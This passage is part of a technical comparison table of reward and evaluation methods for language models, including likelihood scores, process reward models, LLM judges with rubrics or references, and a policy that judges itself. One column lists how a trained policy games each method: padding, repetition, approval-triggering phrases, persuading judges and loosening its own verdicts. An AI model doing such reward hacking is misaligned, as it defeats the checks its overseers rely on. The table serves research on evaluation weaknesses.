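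| Likelihood of the response | A scoring model | One pass | Favours predictable text | Repeats itself |
| Likelihood of a reference answer | A reference answer | One pass | Undervalues good responses that differ from the reference | States or imitates the likely answer |
| Likelihood gain per step | A reference answer and a division into steps | A measurement after each step | Credits any step that hints at the answer | Adds detours or splits steps, if only gains count |
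| Process reward model | Labelled steps to train it | An extra model | Accepts empty steps | Adds or omits steps, depending on how scores combine |
| Language-model score for each action | A description of the state | One call per action | Misreads the state | Repeats approved actions |
| Judge with a single score | A grading prompt | One call per response | Favours length and familiar phrasing | Pads, or writes text that persuades judges |
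| Judge with a reference answer | A reference answer | One call per response | Accepts some wrong answers | Uses phrases that trigger approval |
| Judge with a rubric or checklist | Criteria for each prompt | One call per response or per criterion | Misses faults outside the criteria | Adds claims that satisfy criteria |
| Multiple choice | Pairs with a known preference | Very low | Repeats errors in the preferences | Guesses, or uses cues such as length |
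| Policy as its own judge | A checklist and some labelled examples | Extra passes of the policy | Approves too much | Makes its own verdicts more lenient |
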